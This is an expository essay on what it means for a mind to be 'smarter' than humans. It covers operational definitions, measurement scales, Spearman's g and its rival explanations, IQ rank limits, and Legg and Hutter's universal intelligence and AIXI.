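# What "Smarter" Means: Defining Intelligence Above the Human Level

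## What it takes to define "smarter"

Intelligence usually refers to the abilities a mind uses to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tested it in people since the early twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to produce it in machines since the 1950s. The two fields have no shared definition, and psychologists disagree among themselves about how to define it. In *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?*, the Harvard computer scientist Leslie Valiant argues that people recognise intelligence in many ways, which can be inconsistent, and that the term is no longer useful for humans or machines.

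Debate about advanced AI depends on the idea of machines that are smarter, or much smarter, than people. Writers use "superintelligence" for a mind far above the human level in nearly everything. No one has yet encountered such a mind, so the meaning of "much smarter" has to come from a definition.

### Three comparisons under one word

People use "smarter" to compare one person with another, one species with another, and a machine with a person. The evidence differs each time.

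To call one person smarter than another is to report that they rank in the same order on different tests and at different ages. The American psychologist Edwin Boring described this pattern in test scores for general readers in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). When a large group takes a test, the scores vary widely, and people who retake it cannot change their scores very much however hard they try. When the group takes a different test, the differences among its members are approximately the same. Children improve with age, until about fourteen on average by the figures of the time, but each child tends to keep the same rank among the others.

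The claim that humans are smarter than mice rests on what members of each species manage to do in the wild or in a laboratory, not on such a pattern, because a mouse cannot take the test. Experimenters in Boring's day gave animals a maze to learn or a puzzle-box to open. Boring would not count either task as a test of intelligence until someone had shown that success at it correlated with success at other things.

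A chess program's record against people shows whether it plays chess better than they do, but very little else. Psychologists can roughly predict how a person will do on one mental test from how they did on another, because thousands of people have taken both. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) warns that such correlations among humans need not hold in artificial systems.

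### Defining a property by a procedure

One way to clarify a word like "smarter" is to give it an operational definition, which specifies a procedure for deciding whether, or how far, the term applies. The idea owes its name and much of its influence to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who had a practical reason to care about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to devise a succession of new measures to know what pressures he had reached.

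In a 1927 book, Bridgman drew from this the general doctrine that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. A surveyor lays a ruler along a goal post, while an astronomer times light to the moon and back. Timing light is impossible for distant stars, so astronomers rely on a long chain of inference instead. Bridgman held that these are, strictly, different concepts and deserve different names. He allowed scientists to keep one name where two procedures gave the same numbers over the range in which both worked, but he considered this a practical convenience, not proof that they measured the same thing.

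Boring had taken a similar position on the mind four years earlier, when he wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this seriously, as a starting point to hold "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

The standard objection is that each new test would then define a new property. Changing ten questions would create a second intelligence, and translating the test would create a third. Two psychologists whose tests ranked the same pupils differently would not be disagreeing, because they would be measuring different things. The philosopher Carl Hempel made this objection to Bridgman in 1966, predicting that concepts would multiply unmanageably in practice and endlessly in theory. Another philosopher, Donald Gillies, added that if the procedure is all the concept means, then the procedure is correct by definition and nobody can ask whether it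 is a good one.

Bridgman answered that scientists should demonstrate the unity of a concept rather than assume it. Boring's method was to score many people on both tests and, if the results largely agreed, treat the tests as partial measures of one capacity. This is a fair reply where there are many people to score, but it gives less help in comparisons across species or between people and machines. A person can take a written test, learn a maze and play chess, but people are the only subjects the three procedures have in common.

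Bridgman later conceded that equating meaning with operations went too far, and the psychologists who followed him came to treat operational definitions as provisional tools. This weaker position is the one that is useful for comparing minds. Anyone who calls one mind smarter than another should explain how to test that claim, though the word "smarter" may mean more than any single test measures.

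### Whether a test measures what it should

If a property is more than the score on a test, a test can fail to measure it. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) illustrated the problem while attacking the testers' claims. He proposed imagining a committee ordered to measure the athletic capacity of all men, over their whole careers, using tests that large numbers can take at once in under an hour.

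Suppose the committee settles on a sprint, a jump and a throw. These tests might give each man nearly the same marks every time and still rate a champion marathon runner as a poor athlete. To defend them, the committee would have to show that the marks correlate with other things people mean by "athletic", such as success in several sports or quickness in picking up a new one. Valiant complains that people usually justify intelligence tests this way. There may be no better way to justify a test of something no one can observe directly, but the correlations have only been shown for the population in which they were measured. A horse would beat every man in the sprint, but we couldn't use its time to predict how well it throws.

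### Order, distance and ratio

Even when a test is valid, how much its numbers mean remains an open question. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that readers who see numbers take the intelligence test for something like a ruler. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, described several types of scale, three of which matter here. An ordinal scale gives only an order, an interval scale also gives meaningful differences, and a ratio scale adds a true zero and meaningful ratios.

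Temperature shows how the last two differ. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so differences can be compared. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. The Fahrenheit zero is also a convention, and on that scale the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio is no longer two. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, they are about 293 and 283, so the warmer is about 3.5 per cent hotter. The hardness of minerals is only ordinal. Diamond scratches corundum, and any pair of numbers that puts diamond higher records that fact equally well.

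Test scores rank low in this scheme. The table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which follows Stevens's own later version, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which express a result relative to the average, as interval, with a question mark. An example shows the reason for caution. Ann solves 10 questions on a test, Ben 20 and Carla 40, so Carla appears to be twice as good as Ben. Now add ten easy questions that all three solve. The scores become 20, 30 and 50, and Carla's score is no longer double Ben's, though nobody's ability has changed. Add twenty hard questions as well, of which Carla solves fifteen and the others none, and her lead over Ben grows from 20 points to 35. The ratios and differences between scores depend on the choice of questions, but the order stays the same as long as the new questions draw on the same ability.

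The claim that A is "smarter" than B therefore requires only a ranking. "Much smarter" also requires some way to tell a large gap from a small one. "Twice as smart" requires a ratio scale, where zero means no intelligence at all, and no ordinary test score has such a zero.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its influence on data analysis, including the design of statistical software. They mainly dispute which methods an analyst may apply to which data. The example of Ann, Ben and Carla does not depend on who is right.

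### Two definitions of a mind far above the human level

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later definitions derive from this one. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones.

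In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they accomplish things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed the wording to a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is now the common definition.

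Writers on AI safety also use a finer scale that grades performance in one domain at a time. "Superhuman" on its own means better than every human at a stated task or in a stated domain.

| Level | Performance in the domain | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most people | An order, against a sample of people |
| Par-human | About as good as most people, better in places and worse in others | An order, across several parts of the domain |
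| Weakly superhuman | Better than everyone most of the time, and than most people all of the time | An order, over many trials against the best people |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than everyone by a wide margin | A distance beyond the best person |
| Optimal | As good as performance can be | A proof, or a complete search of the possibilities |

In these terms, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. Including the optimal level fixes a flaw in Good's wording, because no machine can far surpass a careful child at tic-tac-toe, a game that two careful players always draw.

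Good and Bostrom both compare intelligence field by field, so they don't need a single scale. But both rely on "surpass", "smarter" or "exceeds" without saying how to measure the difference, or how large it must be to count as far or great. A record of games would measure it in chess, but there is no agreed contest for general wisdom. A reviewer of Bostrom's book, in *machine learning futures 6* (2016), complained that Bostrom "never defines what he means by intelligence" while defining superintelligence as outperforming humans in it.

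Bostrom's defenders can answer that a concept may be useful before anyone can measure it. When Bridgman criticised general relativity for straying too far from measurement, Einstein replied that not every assertion of a physical theory needs its own test. They can add that the choice of measure would hardly matter if a machine outdid every person at everything by any reasonable measure. This reply works for that extreme case but is little help with a machine that is ahead by some measures and behind by others.

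Chalmers reserves the term superintelligence for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale. Suppose some measure gives the mouse 1, the human 100 and a machine 199. Both gaps are 99, so the machine qualifies. Taking the base-ten logarithm of each score preserves the order, but the mouse now has 0, the human 2 and the machine about 2.3. To qualify, the machine would need 4, which is 10,000 on the original measure. Chalmers sees a related problem with the argument that machines will design ever smarter machines. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. He therefore admits only measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough. Those intuitions come from dealing with people and animals, and they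 are least secure above the human range.

### Stretching a scale past its range

Current AI systems are superhuman at many tasks and below human level at others, and most of the scales available for describing them use units based on human performance. The choice of scale became more important in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be.

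Scientists have tried to extend a scale beyond its range before, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes one attempt that went wrong. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass thermometers. He noticed that clay shrinks at great heat, so he built a new scale by assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above red heat. The new scale had no point in common with the mercury scale. Wedgwood later connected the two using the expansion of silver, which he could measure at the top of the mercury range and the bottom of the clay range, and calculated a temperature of 21,877 degrees Fahrenheit for his air-furnace.

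The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell without a better thermometer that the converted figures were wrong. They put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that the metal melts very soon after it glows bright red, with no great increase in fuel or draught. Daniell was relying on the rough knowledge that more fuel gives more heat and that a steady fire warms its contents steadily. This knowledge held both below and above the limit of the old instrument.

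A scale of intelligence that extends past the best human needs to be checked against signs of greater ability that are independent of the test and hold both below and above the human maximum. The main definitions of intelligence suggest different signs: agreement among many tests, success in reaching goals, efficiency in learning, and accuracy in prediction.

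## Intelligence as what mental tests have in common

Psychologists first looked for intelligence in the agreement among different tests. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared schoolchildren's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination. He measured how closely the results agreed using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together. Every pair of measures correlated positively. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.51 between mathematics and music. The weakest, between music and pitch discrimination, was still 0.40.

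Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. People who know many words also tend to be good at rotating shapes in their heads, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. Hundreds of later studies found the same thing, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

### Extracting the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To explain this, Spearman proposed that each score depends on a single general statistical factor, which he labelled g, and on something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If two tests share nothing except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

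Take four tests with loadings of 0.8 (reasoning), 0.7 (vocabulary), 0.6 (mental rotation) and 0.5 (memory for digits). Spearman's model predicts these correlations:

| | Reasoning | Vocabulary | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | | |
| Rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Psychologists see only the correlations and have to calculate the loadings from them. To find the loading of the reasoning test, they can multiply its correlations with vocabulary and rotation (0.56 × 0.48) and divide by the correlation between vocabulary and rotation (0.42). This gives 0.64, the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. Using digit memory in place of rotation gives 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35, which is again 0.64. If the two answers differed by more than chance allows, one shared factor could not account for all the correlations. Factor analysis, the statistical method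 that grew out of this work, uses the whole table at once to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations.

The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that is associated with g. In the example, the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, which average about 44 per cent. Kovacs and Conway give 40 to 50 per cent for real batteries of varied tests. At least half of the variation in people's scores therefore has other sources, such as narrower abilities and measurement error.

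Kovacs and Conway also point out that g follows algebraically from the positive correlations. If all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor on which every test loads positively. Extracting g does not explain the correlations or add any evidence of a general ability beyond them.

### The hierarchy of abilities

A single factor does not fully explain the correlations between tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g predict, and so do different tests of spatial skill. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to replace g with a set of separate primary abilities. But these abilities correlated with one another, so a general factor reappeared one level above them.

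The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges these findings in three layers. Narrow abilities, such as memory for digits or speed at comparing figures, are at the bottom, and broad abilities are above them. The psychologist Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on new problems where knowledge is little help, from crystallised ability, which is what they have learned. His student John Horn added other broad abilities, including visual and auditory processing and speed. John Carroll put g at the top, which Cattell and Horn had left empty.

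"Smarter" can refer to any of these layers. Two people with the same overall score are equal on g but can differ in their broad abilities, with one stronger in words and the other in shapes. Statistical methods barely distinguish fluid reasoning from g, which is why a single test of abstract puzzles can substitute for a long battery of tests when the test-takers are human.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

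Psychologists agree that the tests correlate but disagree about why. Spearman believed in a common cause, which he pictured as a kind of mental energy. Later, the American psychologist Arthur Jensen favoured the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck, in Britain, favoured the efficiency of transmission between nerve cells. If one of these explanations is right, a smarter person has more of a single quantity, which researchers could in principle measure without a test, even beyond the human range. But nobody has found that quantity. According to Kovacs and Conway, one promising candidate, the condition of the brain's long-distance wiring, accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in g.

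Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. If a mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25. If all the processes matter equally, the two tests' scores will correlate at 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. On this theory, a smarter person has more of the small processes working well. The highest possible score would belong to a mind with all 100 at their best, and the scale would not apply to a mind made of different processes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive manifold under this theory as essentially a measurement artefact, because tests that each measured only one attribute would not correlate.

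Jensen and Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although such tests should draw on few processes. They added that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly while similar ones correlate only modestly, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, whereas Thomson's theory predicts a general decline. These objections rest on evidence from outside the table of correlations, which is necessary because the correlations alone cannot distinguish Thomson's account from a general factor, as statisticians have proved.

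A third explanation, mutualism, starts from child development. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish can all be in good condition because each helps the others. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child find better strategies, which then help the child use memory better. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 mental processes each, and gave every process its own limit on growth, independent of the others. When the processes did not interact, the final scores hardly correlated. When each process gave every other a small boost, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single general factor fitted the data well, although the simulation contained no such factor.

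In the equations, each process settles at its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen processes' levels. If every limit is 3, every process settles at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. If one limit then rises from 3 to 4, that process climbs to about 13.1, and each of the others gains about 0.2 without any change in its own limit. A smarter person in this model has been luckier in their limits overall. One person may score high because of a high limit for memory, another because of a high limit for language, and a third because none of their limits is low.

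Everyone in the main simulation has the same interaction strength, 0.05. Raising it to 0.06 would increase scores from 12 to 30 with the same limits of 3. Slightly above 0.06, scores would grow without end, which van der Maas and colleagues rule out as unrealistic for people. A different kind of mind might have a different interaction strength, and comparing people would then be little help in estimating how far ahead of humans it could be.

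Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, process overlap, focuses on why people fail. Most test questions require executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as skills specific to words or shapes. A question that needs both is like two hurdles in a row, so the chance of success is the chance of clearing one multiplied by the chance of clearing the other. If two people clear the verbal hurdle 90 and 50 per cent of the time, and both clear the executive hurdle 95 per cent of the time, their success rates are about 86 and 48 per cent, which makes the verbal difference obvious. If both clear the executive hurdle only 30 per cent of the time, the rates are 27 and 15 per cent. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on every kind of test and hide differences in specific skills.

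This explains why correlations among tests are weaker in people of higher ability, a finding reported by Kovacs and Conway (2019) that bears directly on minds above the human level. They cite experiments on goal neglect, in which people understand an instruction but fail to act on it. The lapse is nearly universal among people more than one standard deviation below average in fluid reasoning and rare among those above average. Without that bottleneck, performance depends mostly on specific skills. Kovacs and Conway therefore treat IQ as an index, like socioeconomic status, which summarises someone's income and education but does not cause them. "Smarter" then means having a higher weighted sum, and that sum is least informative for the people at the top. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) treats their theory as support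 for g theory rather than a rival to it.

More than one of these explanations can be partly true. Kovacs and Conway's model leaves room for mutualism and for the brain's wiring. But only the common-cause explanation implies a single quantity that a much smarter mind could have much more of.

### A difference between people

Even if g is well established, it might not be a quantity inside anyone's head. The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom has argued this for two decades. Borsboom et al. (2009) imagine two teams of extraterrestrials who study cars. One team takes a few cars apart and finds a fuel system, a cooling system and a transmission. The other observes the whole population of cars from outside and concludes that they differ in sportiness, reliability and luxury. Both teams are right. Sporty cars do tend to have more cylinders, but sportiness is not a part that a mechanic could find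 inside a car.

Factor analysis of test scores relies on differences between people, so without them there is nothing to analyse. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would not have g. Jensen, one of g's leading defenders, agreed that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1", meaning by studying a single person.

One factor can describe a population well even when several factors operate in some of its members. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues showed this by simulating people whose abilities varied over time, some with one underlying factor and others with up to four. When the researchers analysed the simulated population at one moment, a single factor fitted it well, but they could not tell from that fit how any one individual worked.

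Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, looked for the gap in real people. Over roughly six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 performed nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days each. This let the researchers test whether a person who did better than usual on one task also did better than usual on the others that day. The general factor was much less prominent in these daily changes than in the differences between people, and its structure varied from person to person.

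A defender of g can reply that g is supposed to be stable, so daily changes reflect sleep, mood or practice. Borsboom et al. accept that a perfectly constant ability would produce no daily correlations, but they conclude that data of this kind then can't show that g operates within a person either. They contrast g with height, which explains both why adults reach shelves that children can't and why a child can reach higher each year. Nobody has shown that g likewise explains both differences between people and changes within one person.

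The philosopher Naftali Weinberger raised a different objection, that anything that causes test scores must act within the people who take the tests. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credited the argument with making clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are. The dispute matters for machines because a single system on its own has no g to compare. Saying that "this system has more g than any human" requires a population that includes both the system and humans, in which the same tests correlate in the same way.

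### What an IQ score counts

An IQ score shows where a person's test result ranks in a population. The test's publisher gives it to a large sample of people, ranks their raw scores, and converts them to a bell curve with an average of 100. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is set at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. About 1 person in 31,600 scores 160 or higher, which is at least four standard deviations above average.

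| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this level | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8.3 billion | 1 |

These figures assume that the bell curve holds exactly at the extremes, which an ordinary sample is too small to check. Among 2,000 people, the expected number with an IQ of 160 or more is 0.06. The highest-ranked of the 8 billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195, whatever that person could do. If the same person became ten times better at everything, their IQ would stay the same because their rank would not change.

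An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^783 would score that high, and the observable universe contains only an estimated 10^80 atoms. The score would therefore describe a position in a population that could never exist. A score of 1,000 doesn't make sense under the older method of calculating IQ either. That method divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 200. To score 1,000, a six-year-old would have to perform like an average sixty-year-old, but average performance on these tests stops rising long before sixty.

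A rank also depends on who else is in the population. Kovacs and Conway note that people gained as much as 15 IQ points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning during the twentieth century, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. At the fastest rate, someone average today would have scored 115 on the previous generation's scale. If publishers added a billion high-scoring machines to the reference population, every human IQ would fall, even though people's abilities had stayed the same.

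A "smarter" person, in terms of IQ, is therefore one who ranks higher, and a "much smarter" person ranks above far more people. Neither term describes how much more a mind can do. Item response theory, another method psychologists use, places questions and test-takers on one scale, but IQ itself is not defined beyond the range of the population.

### Achievement within the top one per cent

A high rank might still correspond to something in the world. Some people have long suspected that ability stops mattering above some threshold, so that the top 1 in 10,000 accomplish no more than the rest of the top 1 in 100. Ordinary school tests cannot settle this because the most able children all get nearly everything right (a ceiling effect). The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoided the problem by giving the SAT, an American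 college entrance test, to children under 13. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe a planned 50-year study of more than 6,000 participants in five cohorts. The study recruited most participants by inviting children who scored in the top few per cent on school tests to take a harder one.

*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,037 males and 613 females who had ranked in the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning at age 13, in the 1970s. About four decades later, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and held 681 patents. These results far exceeded what one would expect from a random group of the same size.

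Students ranked in the top 1 in 10,000 if they scored at least about 700 on the mathematical part of the SAT or 630 on the verbal part before the age of 13. Medical Xpress (2016) reported on 259 such students from a similar programme at Duke University. Of these, 37 per cent had doctorates, 7.5 per cent had earned tenure as college professors and 9 per cent held at least one patent by the age of 40.

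The tenure rate is higher in the more select group, as one would expect if differences within the top 1 per cent still matter. But the comparison is rough, because the 7.5 per cent amounts to about 19 people and seems to include posts outside the major research universities. The Duke students could also qualify through verbal ability, and they had fewer years to earn tenure. The figures are evidence against a sharp threshold, but they don't show how much each further increase in ability matters.

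They also cover only a short stretch of the scale. Converted to IQ, the top 1 per cent begins at about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156. A stretched scale needs an outside check, and the study provides one, since a patent is evidence of ability that does not depend on the SAT. Tenure is weaker evidence of how far apart people are in ability, because candidates compete for a limited number of posts and need only be ahead of the others. Ability was also not the only cause. Medical Xpress (2007) quotes Benbow and Lubinski's view that it "takes much more than exceptional abilities" to develop exceptional scientific expertise. People in the top 1 in 10,000 still share human lifespans, schools and motives with everyone else. A machine might not, so we cannot assume that the trend extends to it.

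### Gould's and Gardner's criticisms

The best-known attack on g came from the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould accused psychologists of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. Factor analysis can describe the same table of correlations with a large general factor or, as Thurstone did, with several separate abilities, and these descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Gould argued that the data therefore cannot show that g is real.

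Psychometricians reply that the descriptions without g are incomplete. Thurstone's abilities fit the data only when they correlate with one another, and those correlations produce g again. Kovacs and Conway, who reject a general ability, report that sufficiently varied test batteries yield identical general factors, so g is not an artifact of the choice of tests. Schmiedek and colleagues note that g also predicts differences in education, work, health and mortality. Jensen denied that g was a mental process.

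These replies successfully defend g as a summary. They don't show that it is a thing, because a summary can also predict outcomes, as socioeconomic status predicts health and mortality. For most uses of IQ tests, a good summary is enough. Gould's objection is harder to dismiss when someone imagines a machine with five times as much g as a person, because g would then have to be a quantity that can grow.

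The American psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the idea of a single intelligence. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Part of his evidence was that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. Kovacs and Conway cite similar cases of patients who lost spatial skills but kept verbal ones, or the reverse.

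Critics answer that Gardner's intelligences are far from independent when psychologists test them. Even music correlated with mathematics and languages in Spearman's data. A hierarchy with broad abilities is also consistent with the effects of selective brain damage, because an injury may impair one broad ability and spare the others. Critics also regard bodily and musical skill as talents that Gardner merely renamed "intelligences". This last objection is about what the word "intelligence" should mean, so no experiment could settle it.

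Gardner's picture of independent intelligences fits people poorly, but it could still fit another kind of mind. When van der Maas and colleagues weakened the links between groups of processes in their model, the general factor faded and the result came to resemble such a set of intelligences. If the positive manifold in people comes from how human minds develop or how human tests overlap, that is a reason to take Chalmers's warning about artificial systems seriously. Researchers would need to test those systems separately to find out whether they show a positive manifold.

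## Intelligence as the power to achieve goals

Correlations between tests require a population of test-takers, so they can't measure how smart a single machine is. AI researchers wanted a definition that applies to a single agent, whether a person, a fly or a program. Under the best-known candidate, a smarter agent achieves more of its goals in more kinds of situations.

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. They started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence and rejected an IQ-style ranking because the population of machines would keep changing. They found that ten of these definitions similarly describe an individual who pursues some kind of success in partly unknown surroundings and therefore has to learn. Legg and Hutter condensed this to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

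### From the definition to a formula

To put success into a formula, Legg and Hutter measure it with a numerical reward. Each time the agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward. Rewards let a tester teach a goal to an agent that has no language, as animal trainers do. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds on average. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent notices and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward from any environment at 1, so an agent's expected total is always between 0 and 1.

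Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. IQ tests mark 10 as the right answer. This weighting rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

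Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. This quantity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short program can print them in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves it. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of weight times expected reward over all computable environments:

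universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × expected reward

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003 = 0.253, and agent B scores 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.016 = 0.241. A is smarter by this measure because it does so well in the simplest environment, even though B earns more in the other two.

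Legg and Hutter used the formula to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores very low, because it gets almost no reward outside chess. A crude program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. It scores higher still if it remembers two steps back, and higher again if it also plans two steps ahead.

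A high score doesn't guarantee success on a particular occasion. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each, "Yes or no?" Players who say yes keep the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter call this dumb luck, and averaging over many environments limits its effect on the score.

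### AIXI and the two ends of the scale

Hutter had already defined an ideal agent, called AIXI, that earns the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one a starting probability based on its weight. After every observation, it updates these probabilities. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Universal intelligence is the expected reward in an environment drawn at random using the same weights. AIXI maximises this quantity by definition.

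Even AIXI doesn't get the full reward in every environment. Suppose an agent may press one button, once. The left button gives a reward of 1 in a 2-bit environment and nothing in a 3-bit one, and the right button does the opposite. AIXI can't tell which environment it is in, so it presses left and scores 0.25. It would have to know its environment in advance to score 0.375.

No real machine can be AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation, but it still serves as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. It doesn't calculate any scores, and it argues that a continuum makes a precise threshold for superintelligence unnecessary. It also notes that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks,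 but that AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks broadens, provided it has seen the same training data.

Under this definition, "smarter" means a higher weighted sum. That sum can rank any two agents, but a score twice as high does not mean twice the intelligence, because the lowest-scoring agent is itself highly capable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that avoids reward as skilfully as AIXI obtains it. An agent that acts at random scores higher, and gets one half if the weights are suitably symmetric.

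Differences between scores are easier to interpret because they are differences in expected reward, but demanding tasks hardly affect them. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, going from hopeless to perfect play changes the score by at most 2^−1000, a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. If people already do well in the simple environments that carry most of the weight, a machine could surpass them in every science and still score only a tiny fraction higher. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people do so well. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score about as high as a person.

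### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another such computer changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two. The change hardly matters for the complexity of a trillion coin tosses. But a weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

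In the example with three environments, suppose a different language describes the first in 3 bits and the second in 2. Agent A now scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.166, and agent B scores 0.0625 + 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.278. B is now smarter than A, although neither agent has changed.

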